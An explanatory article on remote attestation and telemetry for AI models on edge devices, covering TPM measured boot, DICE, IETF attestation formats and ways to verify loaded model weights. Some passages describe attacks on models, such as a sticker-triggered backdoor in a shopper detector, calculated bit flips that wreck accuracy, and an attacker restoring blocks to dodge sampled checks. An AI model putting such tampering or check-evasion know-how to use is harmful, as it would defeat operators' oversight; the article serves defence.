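# Remote attestation and lightweight telemetry for AI models on edge devices

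## What does an operator need to know about an AI model running on a distant device?

An edge device is a computer, such as a camera, phone, car or factory controller, that runs an AI model near the source of its data rather than in a data centre. The operator, whoever is responsible for the model, may never see the device again after installation, but can monitor it through remote attestation and telemetry. In remote attestation, the device sends signed evidence of its state, chiefly of the software it has loaded, to a distant party that checks the evidence. Telemetry is the stream of readings that the device collects about itself and its model and sends to the operator, such as temperature, frames processed per second and the number of objects detected.

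*A Hardware-Aware Comprehensive Study of Edge Vision Deployment* (Le, Le and Vo, 2026) gives four reasons for running computer vision on the device. A local model responds within a predictable time, which matters for a robot arm, and it keeps working when the network drops. It also avoids the ongoing cost of streaming video to a cloud service. Pictures of people or production lines can stay on the device, which makes privacy rules easier to meet. Microsoft's September 2026 guidance, *How to secure edge AI in customer-owned environments*, adds two more reasons. Operators have a freer choice of model, and countries or companies that want sovereignty can keep the work within their own territory or premises.

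Running a model on an edge device reduces the operator's control. In a cloud service, other companies own the hardware and platform and vouch for them and for the weights (the learned numbers that make up a model). According to Microsoft, much of that work falls to the customer on the edge, where an attacker may be able to physically access the machine.

### Three classes of device

Microcontrollers, the smallest edge devices, are cheap single chips that combine a processor and memory and run things like thermostats. The STM32F746, a common test chip in research, has 320 KB of working memory and 1 MB of permanent storage, and chips like it draw milliwatts. Even a compressed version of MobileNetV2, an image classifier for phones, needs 1.7 MB of working memory, more than five times what that chip has. Models for microcontrollers are therefore tiny, and they are slow. Among the object detectors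 that Le and colleagues list for these chips, the fastest set-ups took 0.1 to 1 second per image and scored 7 to 17 out of 100 on a standard accuracy measure. The most accurate scored 35 to 41 and took 1.3 to 12.8 seconds. *Future of Edge AI in biodiversity monitoring* (2026) lists the AudioMoth, a wildlife sound recorder, with only 16 KB of memory and a deep-sleep current of 0.9 microamps. A device like that saves its battery by sleeping, so a request for evidence has to wake it.

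Phones and small Arm boards (Arm is the processor design in nearly all phones) are in the middle of the range. They run a full operating system and have gigabytes of memory. An iPhone 11 has 4 GB, more than ten thousand times the 320 KB above, and one version of the Raspberry Pi 5, a board that hobbyists and small manufacturers use, has 8 GB. *Lightweight Transformer Architectures for Edge Devices in Real-Time Applications* (2026) puts the power draw at 5 to 8 watts for Qualcomm's Snapdragon 8 phone chip and 3 to 5 watts for the AI part of Apple's A17. A full operating system leaves room for checking and monitoring programs, but it also contains far more code in which an intruder can find a mistake.

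The top tier is GPU modules, small boards with a processor, a graphics chip and memory, which manufacturers build into their own products. NVIDIA's Jetson family is the usual example. NVIDIA lists the entry-level Orin Nano with 4 or 8 GB of memory and a power range of 7 to 25 watts, and the largest, Thor, with 128 GB and 40 to 130 watts. *EdgeReasoning* (2025) lists the AGX Orin, which sits between them, with 64 GB and 15 to 60 watts. *Characterizing the Performance of Accelerated Jetson Edge Devices* (2025) describes two features that matter for monitoring. The processor and the GPU share one memory, so a logging program that uses a gigabyte leaves that much less for the model. Each module also has several power modes with different clock speeds, so a camera that suddenly runs slowly may only have had its power mode changed.

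### Ten thousand cameras in shops

A company might run 10,000 cameras in shops, each with an 8 GB Jetson Orin Nano. Every camera runs the same detection model, which processes 30 frames a second and draws labeled boxes around people and products. The cameras connect to the company over a mobile link billed by the gigabyte.

At 30 frames a second, a device has 33 milliseconds for each frame. In a benchmark that Le and colleagues collected, the small detector YOLOv8s took 22 milliseconds a frame on the Orin Nano (45.5 frames a second). The larger YOLOv8m took 50 milliseconds (20 frames a second), which is too slow. So the company picks YOLOv8s and has about 11 milliseconds to spare on each frame. Any checking or monitoring has to fit into that time or run on parts of the chip that the model leaves idle. The spare time may be longer, since the survey lists an Orin Nano with 512 GPU cores and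 NVIDIA (2024) lists 1,024 for the 8 GB module. It may also be shorter, because a real product has other work to do on each frame.

The company will receive summaries and a few images, because sending back all the video for inspection would not work. At 4 megabits a second, a modest rate for high-definition video, one camera running round the clock produces 43 GB a day, and the fleet about 430 TB. Compressing the video also occupies one or two of the module's six processor cores, according to NVIDIA's datasheet. Nobody could watch all the video anyway, since each camera handles 2.6 million frames a day and the fleet nearly 26 billion.

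### Two questions that come apart

The company needs to know whether each camera is running the approved software and model, and whether the model is working well. It has to check these separately, because an approved model that is properly installed can still perform worse than it did in testing, and a camera running unapproved software or an unapproved model can still work well.

Suppose a shop assistant moves a shelf and knocks the camera, so that it now points at the ceiling lights and the top half of the aisle. Every file on the device still has the right cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint calculated from the file's contents that changes if any part of the file changes. The evidence therefore passes every check, but the model misses most of the customers. Only telemetry can reveal the problem. The camera used to count 900 people a day and now counts 40, while the till receipts hold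 steady. Drift, a change over time in the images a model receives, can do the same damage more slowly.

Attestation can catch tampering that telemetry misses. An intruder could replace the weights of a shopper-counting model with a version that behaves like the original except when someone wears a particular sticker, in which case it detects nobody. Researchers call such a hidden trigger a backdoor. The altered model is as accurate as the approved one on ordinary shoppers, so frame rate, daily counts and confidence scores all look normal until someone walks in with the sticker. A hash of the weights would differ from the approved value immediately.

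Checking what is running involves both the runtime, meaning the platform and the programs that execute the model, and the components it loads, such as the weights. Microsoft treats trust in the two separately. An approved runtime can still load a poisoned model. Likewise, a correct hash of the weights on the shop cameras gives little assurance if an intruder controls the program that feeds images to the model or passes on its results.

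Telemetry also depends on attestation more than the reverse. Telemetry comes from software on the device, so an intruder who controls that software can falsify the readings. *Beyond Training* (2026), a taxonomy of ways to govern AI systems in use, makes a similar distinction for regulators, who use monitoring to learn what happened and verification to confirm that the monitoring report is true. Similarly, if attestation covers the telemetry program, a camera operator has some reason to believe its readings, but good readings alone don't show that the approved model produced them.

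### Who has a stake in the camera

The model provider trained the detector, sells the use of it, and does not want anyone to copy the weights. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues), a reference document from the internet standards body IETF, describes a use case in which a manufacturer's service releases a model, or the key that decrypts it, only to a device that has passed attestation. The manufacturer may want to keep even the customer who bought the device from seeing the model.

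That document also gives the usual names for the roles. The device is the attester, the party that checks its evidence is the verifier, and the party that acts on the verifier's result is the relying party, which here is the service that holds the key. One company can fill several of these roles.

The operator runs the camera service and is responsible for its mistakes. Someone else may own the device, perhaps a franchisee who paid for the camera and would like to use it for other things. *Trusted Execution Environment Provisioning (TEEP) Architecture*, another IETF document, by Pei, Tschofenig and colleagues, distinguishes a device's owner, administrator and user for similar reasons. It describes machines in which one party controls the ordinary operating system while a remote party controls a protected area of the same hardware. A franchisee's camera would be such a machine if the provider's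 model ran in its protected area.

The shopper being observed fits none of those roles, since she does not own the camera, administer it or, in any normal sense, use it. She cannot request evidence from it, though its telemetry may be partly about her.

### Where trouble comes from

A remote attacker can get in over the network, for example through a malicious update to the firmware, the low-level software that controls a device's hardware. *Hardware-Enabled Security*, a 2022 report by Bartock, Souppaya and colleagues for the US standards institute NIST, cites LoJax, firmware malware that came to light in August 2018. It survived reinstallation of the operating system and was invisible to virus scanners running inside that system. Birkholz and colleagues describe malware that stops devices from restarting so that updates never take effect, which means its makers can hold a whole fleet to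 ransom. A fleet of ten thousand identical cameras is an attractive target because a flaw in one is present in all of them.

Someone with physical access to a device can open the case, read the storage chip or swap parts, which no remote intruder can do. This person may be a thief, a repair technician or the owner. Pei and colleagues mention cash machines and connected devices in exposed places, as well as games consoles, where the maker worries about players cheating. An attacker with physical access can work on only one camera at a time, but can take as long as they like. If all 10,000 cameras share one secret key, extracting it from one camera reveals the key for all of them.

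Most problems probably have ordinary causes, such as worn-out storage, a dusty lens, an interrupted update or a router unplugged by a cleaner. From a distance, these faults can look just like an attack. If 100 cameras in a fleet of 10,000 stop reporting, the operator cannot tell from the silence alone whether the cause is a power cut or a break-in.

### What the evidence rests on

The operator cannot rely on the camera's software to report whether it is intact, because altered software can send the same report that intact software would. The device needs some part that an intruder can't access. Hardware makers offer two main ways to provide this.

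A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a part of the processor that the hardware isolates from the main operating system. Code outside the TEE, including the operating system, cannot alter the code inside it or read the data that code uses. Pei and colleagues give the example of a banking app, which could run its login code in the TEE and most of its other code outside. They also caution that the security of TEEs varies by vendor, so the label alone guarantees little about how secure a device is.

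The other is a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a chip, or firmware doing the same job, that generates cryptographic keys and stores small amounts of sensitive data. Unlike a TEE, it does not run the operator's programs. It stores measurements and signs them with a key that other software cannot read. "Measurement" here means a cryptographic hash of a piece of software or a configuration file, as Bartock and colleagues use the term, whereas the measurements in telemetry are ordinary readings such as a temperature. In measured boot, each piece of startup software hashes the next one before handing over control, and the TPM stores the hashes. Birkholz and colleagues note that the TPM does not collect measurements itself, so another component has to supply them. If an intruder controls that component from the start, the TPM will sign false values.

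Checking has to begin with a component that nothing else on the device has checked. This is the root of trust, which Bartock and colleagues define as "a starting point that is implicitly trusted". It is often a little code in read-only memory that runs before anything else. They recommend keeping it as small as possible, because all of it has to be trusted without being checked. An attacker may be able to rewrite a root of trust that consists only of firmware, but nobody can repair a flaw in one that the maker has fixed permanently in hardware. The name refers to trust as Birkholz and colleagues define it, a choice one makes about a system, rather than to trustworthiness, which is a quality the system has.

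The root of trust is one part of the trusted computing base (TCB), which is all the hardware and software that must work correctly for a particular security claim to hold. NIST's *trusted computing base (TCB)* glossary entry formally defines it as all of a computer's protection mechanisms, including hardware, firmware and software, that together enforce a security policy. What the TCB includes depends on the claim. For the claim that a camera started the approved operating system, it includes the root of trust, the TPM and the startup code. For the claim that nobody can read the weights while the model is running, Microsoft points out that the TCB extends to the GPU drivers and direct memory access, which lets hardware read main memory without going through the processor. In the shop cameras the detector runs on the GPU, so a flaw in the driver could expose the weights even if every measurement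 at startup was correct.

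## How does a device prove what software it started?

When a shop camera powers on, it goes through a measured boot, in which each piece of software hashes the next, from the root of trust up to the program that runs the detector. By the time the camera is filming, the TPM holds a record of the whole chain, and the camera can send a signed copy to the verifier.

### How three programs become one value

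The TPM keeps the record in platform configuration registers, memory slots the size of a single hash. Osborn and Challener (2013), in *Trusted Platform Module Evolution*, explain that software cannot write a value straight into a register. It can only send the TPM a hash, which the TPM combines with whatever the register already holds:

new = H(old ‖ H(component))

H is the hash function, and ‖ means joining two values end to end. The register starts at zero. Suppose the camera starts a bootloader (the program that finds and loads the operating system), then the operating system, then the camera application. The register takes three values in turn:

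R1 = H(0 ‖ H(bootloader))

R2 = H(R1 ‖ H(operating system))

R3 = H(R2 ‖ H(application))

A toy rule of the same form is easier to follow by hand. It multiplies the old value by 7, adds the component's measurement, and keeps the last two digits. Suppose the measurements are 12 for the bootloader, 45 for the operating system and 83 for the application.

| What the camera starts | After one component | After two | Final value |
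|---|---|---|---|
| The approved three, in the approved order | 12 | 29 | 86 |
| An altered operating system (46 instead of 45) | 12 | 30 | 93 |
| The approved three, with the application before the operating system | 12 | 67 | 14 |

Altering one component changes the final value even if the other two are intact. Running the components in a different order does too, even if every file is approved. Order matters for security because earlier software controls the conditions in which later software runs.

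The altered operating system in the table cannot hide that it was altered. The bootloader recorded its hash before it ran, and the TPM has no command for removing a hash. The operating system can still send the TPM a false measurement for the application. Under the toy rule that would work, because sending 76 instead of 83 brings the register from 30 to the approved value, 86. With SHA-256, a common hash function with 256-bit output, finding a false measurement that produces the approved value would take about 2^256 guesses.

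Real devices measure far more than three things. strongSwan's *PCR Boot Events* shows the startup log of one Ubuntu Linux PC, which has 136 measurements across several registers. Linux can also keep measuring files after startup and record those measurements in a separate register, usually number 10, according to the IMA documentation's *IMA and EVM Concepts*.

### The verifier's question and its four checks

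The verifier first sends a nonce, a random number it has not used before. Software on the camera passes the nonce to the TPM and requests a quote, a signed statement of the register values. The TPM hashes the register values together with the nonce and signs the result with its attestation key. The camera sends back the quote and a log that lists each measured component in order.

The verifier checks the signature with the matching public key. Because an intruder could generate a key on a laptop and sign anything, the verifier also checks a chain of certificates, which are signed statements vouching for keys. The Trusted Computing Group's *Trusted Platform Module Library* (2019), the industry specification for TPMs, describes how this chain is built. The TPM's maker certifies an endorsement key unique to that TPM. A certificate authority then encrypts a challenge that only this TPM can decrypt,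 and the TPM releases the answer only if it also holds the attestation key. Once the authority receives the right answer, it issues a certificate for the attestation key. The board's maker issues another certificate stating that the TPM is attached to that board. Without it, a genuine TPM in an uncompromised machine could answer for a compromised camera.

An intruder who already runs software on the camera might try to have the TPM sign a forged quote. The specification prevents this with a fixed marker value. Every statement the TPM creates begins with the marker, and the TPM will not use an attestation key to sign outside data that begins with it.

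Next, the verifier compares the nonce in the quote with the one it sent. If they match, the TPM must have signed the quote after receiving that nonce, so the quote cannot be an old one from when the camera was still healthy. The measurements inside may be much older than the signature, because the camera took them when it last started. A later section covers what can change between startup and signing.

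Finally, the verifier applies the register formula to the hashes in the log, one by one, and checks that the result matches the value the TPM signed. If it does, nobody has altered or shortened the log, and the verifier can look up each hash in its list of approved reference values. The log needs no protection of its own, because any change to it would give a different result. It also shows which component differs, which the register value alone cannot.

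Sokolov (2026), in *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence*, ran the exchange on a single workstation with a TPM emulated in software. The stand-in verifier accepted a quote from a good state with a fresh nonce. After Sokolov put a different hash into one register, the signature was still valid but the register no longer matched the reference. When Sokolov replayed the first quote in answer to a new nonce, the nonce check failed. The experiment confirms that the steps work together, but with an emulated TPM it could not test how well a physical one protects its key.

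The verifier has to remember a nonce for each camera until that camera answers, which is a small burden for a fleet. Birkholz and colleagues describe two alternatives. The device can sign a timestamp, but this requires a clock that the verifier trusts, and in many TEEs the only clock is outside the protected area. Or a server can periodically broadcast one value, called an epoch ID, to the verifier and all the cameras. The verifier then doesn't have to remember a separate value for each camera, but an intruder could reuse an earlier quote until the next broadcast.

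### Measured boot and secure boot

Measured boot records which software starts but does not block any of it. If an intruder has replaced the operating system, the bootloader records the hash of the replacement and starts it anyway. The operator finds out only when a verifier examines a quote. In secure boot, by contrast, the device checks the maker's digital signature on the next piece of software and starts it only if the signature is valid.

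Osborn and Challener call measured boot much more comprehensive than the secure boot of Windows 8, in which the firmware checked only the bootloader's signature. Measured boot can also catch an old operating system with a known security hole. The old version still carries the maker's valid signature, so secure boot will start it unless the maker has revoked it, whereas a verifier can take its hash off the approved list. But a camera with only measured boot and no network connection will run altered software for as long as nobody asks it for a quote. A product can use both, and there is a good case for doing so with cameras in ten thousand shops.

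### Roles and message formats

Several companies have to cooperate before the verifier can reach a decision. RFC 9334, the architecture by Birkholz and colleagues that the IETF published in January 2023, therefore defines roles beyond the device, the verifier and the relying party. An endorser, usually the manufacturer, vouches that the device can measure and sign properly, for example by issuing a certificate for a TPM's endorsement key. A reference value provider supplies the approved hashes. The owners of the verifier and the relying party each set the rules their own service uses to make decisions.

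An endorsement covers every genuine device from the same manufacturer, including those that belong to other people. Birkholz and colleagues give the example of a company that wants only its own healthy laptops on its network, not every healthy laptop of the same make. The camera company likewise needs a list of its own 10,000 device keys. Otherwise, a stranger could buy the same model of camera, install the approved software and pass the check.

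The architecture allows two routes. In the passport model, the camera sends its evidence to the verifier, receives a signed result, and shows that result to each service it uses. In the background-check model, the camera sends its evidence to the service, which forwards it to the verifier and waits for the answer. The passport model saves traffic for a camera that uses several services over a metered mobile link, although the result may be out of date by the time it is used. A background check probably suits a service about to hand over a valuable model better, since the service gets a fresh answer when it makes its decision, but the verifier must be reachable at that moment.

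*The Entity Attestation Token (EAT)*, by Lundblade, Mandyam and colleagues, defines a common format for these messages. The IETF published it as RFC 9711 in April 2025. A token is a protected list of claims, each with a name and a value. The simplest example has five claims: a nonce, a device identifier, a number for the manufacturer, the software's name ("Acme IoT OS") and its version (3.1.4). Other standard claims cover measurements, the number of restarts and whether debugging is switched on. Tokens are written in JSON, a text format that people can read, or CBOR, a compact binary format that suits small devices.

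The format sets no minimum level of security. Lundblade and colleagues note that some devices protect the signing key with a TPM or similar hardware, while others use simple software defences. An operator who receives a valid token must therefore still find out what protected the key. The five-claim example contains no hash of the software, so the name and version are only as reliable as the program that filled them in.

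The IETF has not yet finished a standard for the verifier's answer. *Attestation Results for Secure Interactions* (Voit, Birkholz and colleagues, 2026) proposes four tiers for each aspect of a device, such as its hardware, identity and the programs it runs. The verifier can affirm that aspect, warn about it, mark it as contraindicated (the device is untrustworthy in that respect) or give no opinion. *EAT Attestation Results* (Fossati, Voit and colleagues, 2026) puts these verdicts into a token and adds an overall status, which can be no better than the worst verdict. In one of its examples, a device has genuine hardware and a recognised identity but runs unauthorised code, so its overall status is "contraindicated".

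A good overall status may not mean that the verifier has checked everything. In another example, Fossati and colleagues show a device with two parts, a platform and a protected program running on it. The verifier affirms both, but it has checked only the program's identity. They explain that a verifier may have no reference values for such a program, and they leave it to the relying party to complete the check. Suppose a chip maker ran the verifier for the shop cameras. It would know its own firmware but not the company's detector program, so a key service that looked only at the overall status could send the model to a camera whose detector program nobody had checked.

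Both proposals are Internet-Drafts, which expire within six months unless a new revision replaces them. The previous revision of the four tiers, by Voit and colleagues (2025), lapsed in February 2026, three months before its successor appeared. The May 2026 revisions were set to expire on 19 November for the tiers and 27 November for the token. Project Veraison, an open-source verifier, already has libraries for the token format. Operators can use these formats now, but should expect to change their software when the final versions come out.

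### Devices without a separate TPM chip

Many Arm boards have no separate TPM chip, but their processors can run TPM code in a TEE instead. The Trusted Computing Group's specification allows this and gives TrustZone, Arm's technology for setting aside part of a processor as a TEE, as an example. This firmware TPM behaves like a chip to the rest of the software. It has registers and signs quotes that include the nonces it receives.

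A firmware TPM is one of the programs that the board loads during startup, so it cannot receive the first few measurements as they happen. The manual for Trusted Firmware-A, a widely used set of Arm startup code, describes a proof-of-concept workaround in *Interaction between Measured Boot and an fTPM (PoC)*. The early startup code writes its measurements to a log, and the firmware TPM fetches a copy of the log when it starts and adds the entries to its registers. Until then, the log's integrity depends on the early startup code. According to the manual, Arm does not supply a firmware TPM, and the demonstration uses an adapted version of Microsoft's sample code. A board maker therefore has to find, adapt and maintain its own.

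Microcontrollers often have no room even for that. For them the Trusted Computing Group designed DICE, the Device Identifier Composition Engine, which needs little more than a secret, a hash function and a lock. The manufacturer puts a random secret, different for every chip, into the hardware. At power-on, fixed code reads this secret, hashes the first layer of software, and combines the two into a new secret for that layer. It then locks the original secret so that nothing can read it until the next restart. The first layer does the same for the second:

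next secret = H(current secret ‖ H(next layer))

The rule has the same form as the register formula, and a change has a similar effect. If someone alters the second layer, that layer and every layer above it receive different secrets. Each layer can also derive a signing key from its secret and issue a certificate for the next layer's key that includes the next layer's hash. The verifier follows these certificates from the manufacturer's to the last key, which signs the nonce. Altered software has either a key whose certificate contains the wrong hash or no valid certificate.

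In DICE, compromising a lower layer does more damage than compromising a higher one. An intruder who takes over the camera application learns only that application's secret, but one who extracts the first layer's secret can calculate the correct secret for any software above it and so forge valid evidence for programs the device is not running. The first layer should therefore be small and change as seldom as possible. Changing it also gives the device a new identity, so the operator has to enrol it again.

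Even digital signatures may be too slow on the smallest chips. Birkholz and colleagues allow for a symmetric key, a secret shared by the device and the verifier, and cite a DICE scheme as an example. This takes little computation, but anyone who steals the verifier's list of keys can impersonate the entire fleet.

Proving what software started is harder on devices already in the field, since nobody is going to replace the chips in thousands of installed cameras. Some have the older TPM 1.2, which, according to Osborn and Challener, supports only RSA signatures and SHA-1, an older hash function. Finding two inputs with the same SHA-1 hash was meant to take about 2^80 attempts, but by 2013 the best estimate had fallen to about 2^61.5. This weakness mainly helps an attacker who can prepare both files, such as a supplier who submits a harmless program for approval and later swaps in a harmful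 one with the same hash. Matching the hash of a program that someone else wrote is much harder, so these TPMs are still useful, with that reservation.

Without a TPM, the options depend on the chip. Some microcontrollers let the maker permanently write-protect part of the storage, so a final update can put a small measuring program and a key there. The operator then has to assume that the device was clean when the update arrived. Researchers have also tried attestation by timing, in which the verifier asks the device for a checksum of its memory, read in an order that depends on the nonce. The verifier rejects any answer that takes too long, because altered software should need extra time to hide itself. Over a mobile network, delays vary by far more than the difference the verifier is looking for, so this works only at close range. On an old camera with none of these features, a software-only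 report can catch failed updates and honest mistakes, but not a competent intruder. The operator can reasonably keep anything valuable off such a device and put the device on a separate network.

### Releasing a model only to a device that passes

Attestation has an effect only if someone makes something depend on the result. For the shop cameras, access to the key that decrypts the detector's weights depends on it.

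The service that holds the model key must make sure the key reaches the device that passed attestation. Otherwise an intruder could forward a healthy camera's evidence and collect the key on another machine. A common solution is for the camera to generate a new key pair in its TPM and put a hash of the public key in the quote's extra-data field, which the TPM's signature covers. The service then encrypts the model key with that public key. The TPM can be set to use the private key only while its registers hold the approved values, so even the same camera cannot decrypt the model key after starting different software.

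A device can also enforce the rule without a network, using a method Osborn and Challener call sealing. The TPM encrypts a key and will decrypt it only while the registers hold certain values. Microsoft's BitLocker disk encryption works this way, so a PC with an altered bootloader cannot decrypt its disk. A sealed key would let a shop camera start its detector during a network failure if its software had not changed.

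Microsoft's September 2026 guidance recommends that the verifier confirm both the runtime and the components are acceptable before weights, keys or data are released. The verifier uses attestation to judge the runtime and provenance to judge the components. Provenance is a record of where a file came from, which system built it and from what inputs. For the shop cameras, the components include the detector's weights, and the next section covers hashing such large files.

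Microsoft's scheme requires more than a signature on the weights to establish provenance, because an intruder who controls the server that packages the model can make it sign a poisoned version. Microsoft therefore treats the build server as another runtime that has to give evidence about itself, and requires the same of each earlier step, back to hardware that the verifier accepts. This is demanding, since a company that downloads a detector from a public website and adapts it in-house may have no evidence for the first part of the model's history. It would have to decide whether to trust the download or train its own.

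Microsoft says approval should also expire, and describes the release as a renewable lease that ends when fresh evidence no longer matches the approved state. Ending the lease stops the camera from getting the next key, the next model version or new credentials for the company's network, but it cannot take back a key that an intruder has already copied from memory. For sites that are often offline, Microsoft advises checking locally and putting off risky operations when the hardware cannot provide acceptable evidence. For malware that stops a device from restarting, Birkholz and colleagues describe a harsher measure, a timer in protected hardware that forces a restart unless it regularly receives fresh results showing that the device is healthy.

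### Keeping the reference values up to date

Attestation depends on a correct list of approved hashes, and every update changes the list. If the company sends out a new operating system before it updates the verifier, every camera that installs it will fail attestation and, if the key service is strict, stop detecting anything. The verifier therefore needs the new hashes first, and it must accept both old and new ones while the update spreads through the fleet, which can take weeks if some shops switch off their cameras. Afterwards the company has to remove the old hashes, or an intruder could reinstall the old version, with its known security holes, and still pass.

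How much work this is depends on what the verifier compares. Suppose ten components each have two approved versions during a changeover. A verifier that checks only the final register value needs a list of 2^10, or 1,024, acceptable values. A verifier that reads the log needs only 20 hashes, two for each component. Sealed keys can't use the log, because the TPM checks only the registers. The UAPI Group's *Linux TPM PCR Registry* mentions two approaches for sealing: calculating the expected register value in advance, or having the TPM accept any state that a trusted key has signed. The second approach lets the company approve a new version without visiting the camera or sealing its key again.

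Some data differ at every startup, so they can't be checked against a fixed list of expected values. The open-source firmware coreboot, which replaces a computer's original firmware, puts such data in a separate register so that the other values remain predictable, according to its *Measured Boot*.

No single company knows all the hashes. In a shop camera, the chip maker knows the earliest startup code, the board maker knows its own firmware, a software supplier knows the operating system, and the camera company knows its application. *Concise Reference Integrity Manifest* (Birkholz, Fossati and colleagues, 2026) proposes a common format in which each supplier can publish its own part, ideally only for the components it knows best. By its twelfth revision, published on 1 November 2026, the draft had reached the working group's last call, its final round of comments. Even with a common format,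 suppliers could still publish their hashes late, and a small camera company has little leverage over a chip maker that does.

The Trusted Computing Group describes shortening the list by recording who signed each component instead of its exact hash. Routine updates from the same supplier then pass without any change to the reference values, but so does every old, flawed version the supplier ever signed. The group therefore suggests recording both the signer and the hash, so that the verifier can accept a supplier's software in general but reject particular versions. The company then has to keep a list of bad versions, which is usually much shorter than a list of all the good ones, but this approach is safe only if suppliers report flaws promptly.

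## How can it prove which model it has loaded?

Measured boot covers the shop camera's software up to the program that runs the detector. That program then reads the detector's weights from storage. Unless something hashes the weights too, the camera's quote will be the same whichever model it loads. The simplest remedy is to hash the weights file like any other component and record the result in a TPM register. But a single hash at startup takes more computation for weights than for software, and it provides less assurance.

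### Why weights are a special case

Weights are often much larger than the software that uses them. *Tessera* (Naskar, 2026) gives a size of 46.8 MB for ResNet-18, a fairly small image classifier. GPT-2 XL, a language model from 2019, has about 1.5 billion weights, or 6 GB at four bytes each. Hashing reads every byte, so a check that is instant for a bootloader can take several seconds for a model.

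Weights are also data that the processor multiplies by and never runs as instructions, so an altered model goes through the same steps as the approved one. Alsharkawy, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) point out in *TrustSeed* that control-flow attestation, which checks whether a program ran its instructions in a permitted order, therefore can't detect the change. Weights also stay in ordinary memory for as long as the camera runs, and an attacker can change them there without touching the model file. Rowhammer, for example, flips bits in a memory chip by accessing neighbouring rows very frequently.

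Changing a few values can ruin a model. In the 8-bit format common on edge devices, the number 5 is 00000101, and flipping the first bit turns it into −123. Alsharkawy and colleagues flipped three bits in RoBERTa, a language model they used to classify sentences as positive or negative, and its accuracy fell from 94% to 50%, no better than guessing. One flipped bit in GPT-2 Medium raised its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, from 37.7 to about 7 × 10^44. Javaheripi and Koushanfar (2021), in *HASHTAG*, needed an average of 8 flips to make ResNet-18 less accurate than random guessing, and only 3 for MobileNet. In all these attacks, the attacker calculated which bits would do the most harm. Random memory errors are usually much less damaging.

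### Four ways to check the weights

Suppose the shop camera's detector takes up 40 MB, which the company divides into 10,000 blocks of 4 KB.

The most direct method is to hash all the model's weights when it loads. If a processor core hashes 1 GB per second, this takes 40 milliseconds for the detector and 6 seconds for GPT-2 XL. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) describes a system that hashes its weights once at startup and reuses the result for every later attestation. This saves time, but the recorded hash won't change if a bit flips the next day. The program also has to hash the copy in memory that the detector will use. If it hashes the file and then reads it from storage again, an intruder can swap the file in between. The hash should also cover the settings, because raising the detector's confidence threshold to 0.99 would make it miss most shoppers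 without changing any weights.

Authenticated decryption suits a provider who also wants to keep the weights secret. The provider encrypts the weights and calculates a tag, a short code that depends on the key and on every byte of the encrypted data. The camera recalculates the tag as it decrypts and rejects the model if the two differ. The camera has to decrypt the weights anyway, so the check adds little computation. The camera cannot confirm a tag until it has read everything the tag covers, so a large model needs to be split into blocks, each with its own tag. Each tag should also cover the block's position, or an attacker could swap two blocks undetected.

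Anyone who has the key can make valid tags, so if the cameras share a key, an attacker who extracts it can make a poisoned model that all of them accept. The provider can prevent this by also signing a hash of the model, because the cameras then need only the public key, which can't be used to sign.

Encryption without a tag does not detect changes. Naskar's Tessera is a design for a circuit that decrypts weights on their way from main memory to the AI accelerator. It uses an encryption mode in which flipping one bit of the encrypted data flips the same bit of the decrypted weight, so an attacker who can write to memory can alter weights without knowing the key. Naskar calls this the highest-priority gap and suggests adding a tag for each 64-byte piece of memory, plus a hash tree, but leaves the design for later. Nobody has built the rest of Tessera either. Its projected speed, 98.4% of what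 the memory can deliver, comes from a model based on timings from three existing machines. *GuardNN* (2020), an earlier accelerator design with both encryption and integrity checks, was built as a prototype. It slowed inference (running the model on an input) by about 3%, but that figure is for keeping data confidential and may not include the slowdown from detecting changes.

Ordinary decryption leaves the weights readable after loading, and a circuit like Tessera would protect them at that stage. Naskar loaded three models on a Jetson AGX Xavier and recovered every byte of their weights from the shared memory, using administrator rights but no security flaw.

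With a hash tree, the camera can check one block of the model without reading the others. The company hashes each block, hashes those hashes in pairs, and repeats this until one hash, the root, remains. The camera needs to trust only the root, which the company can sign or add to the verifier's reference values. To check a 4 KB block, the camera hashes it, combines the result with the neighbouring hash, and works up through 14 levels to the root, using 14 stored hashes, or 448 bytes. The whole tree adds about 1.6% to the model's size. Hash trees are most useful for a large model that the device loads piece by piece. A camera that reads its whole model at startup gains less, although a failed check still shows which block is wrong.

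Hashing random samples of the model has the least overhead. In each round, the verifier picks some blocks and asks for a hash of those blocks combined with a nonce.

| Method | Data the camera reads, for a 40 MB model | Does it find one altered block? |
|---|---|---|
| Full hash at load | 40 MB | Yes, if the change came before the hash |
| Authenticated decryption | 40 MB, which it has to decrypt anyway | Yes, unless the attacker has the key |
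| Hash tree | 4 KB and 448 bytes of hashes for each block | Yes, when the camera next checks that block |
| Random sample of 1% | 0.4 MB each round | With 1% probability in each round |

### What a random sample misses

If an attacker has altered one block of the 10,000 and the verifier samples 100 of them afresh each round, the chance of catching the change is 100/10,000, or 1%. The attacker's chance of escaping r rounds is 0.99^r, which is still 37% after 100 rounds. To catch the change with 95% probability, the verifier needs

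0.99^r ≤ 0.05, so r ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1

or 299 rounds. With one round an hour, that takes twelve and a half days.

Checking the blocks in a fixed order, 100 at a time, covers the whole model in 100 rounds and is certain to find the altered block if it stays altered. But an attacker who knows the order can restore each block just before its check and then alter it again. The verifier can prevent this by shuffling the blocks into a new secret order for each pass and revealing only the next 100. A block altered right after its check is then checked again within 199 rounds.

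Random sampling works much better against widespread changes. If the attacker has altered 100 blocks instead of one, a single round has a 64% chance of finding at least one, and three rounds have a 95% chance. So sampling is a reasonable way to detect a replaced or retrained model but a poor way to detect a few flipped bits, which can do just as much damage.

### Watermarks, sensitive layers and test inputs

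Researchers have looked for checks that take less computation because they need only part of a model. In *DeepAttest*, Chen, Fu and colleagues (2019) hid a fingerprint in about 10% of a model's weights by training the model a little further. A TEE copied in those weights, extracted the fingerprint and stopped the model if any bit was wrong. Checking once every 100 images added an average of 7.2% to processing time on an Intel desktop processor and 4.4% on a simulated GPU with a TEE. They wanted to let a device maker control which models its customers could run, so the main threat was replacement of the whole model. They chose the 10% so that someone who altered more than 4% of the weights at random would escape detection at most one time in ten. Alsharkawy and colleagues object that an attacker can leave the fingerprinted weights alone and alter the others.

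*AttestLLM* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) extended the idea to language models with billions of weights, too many for most TEEs on phones and small boards. The method hides a signature, called a watermark, in every layer, so the TEE can test any layer separately by feeding it stored inputs and checking its output for the watermark. The TEE tests a few random layers after every 100 tokens (words or parts of words) that the model generates. On an eight-core Arm board, this increased the time per token by 8% to 9% on average.

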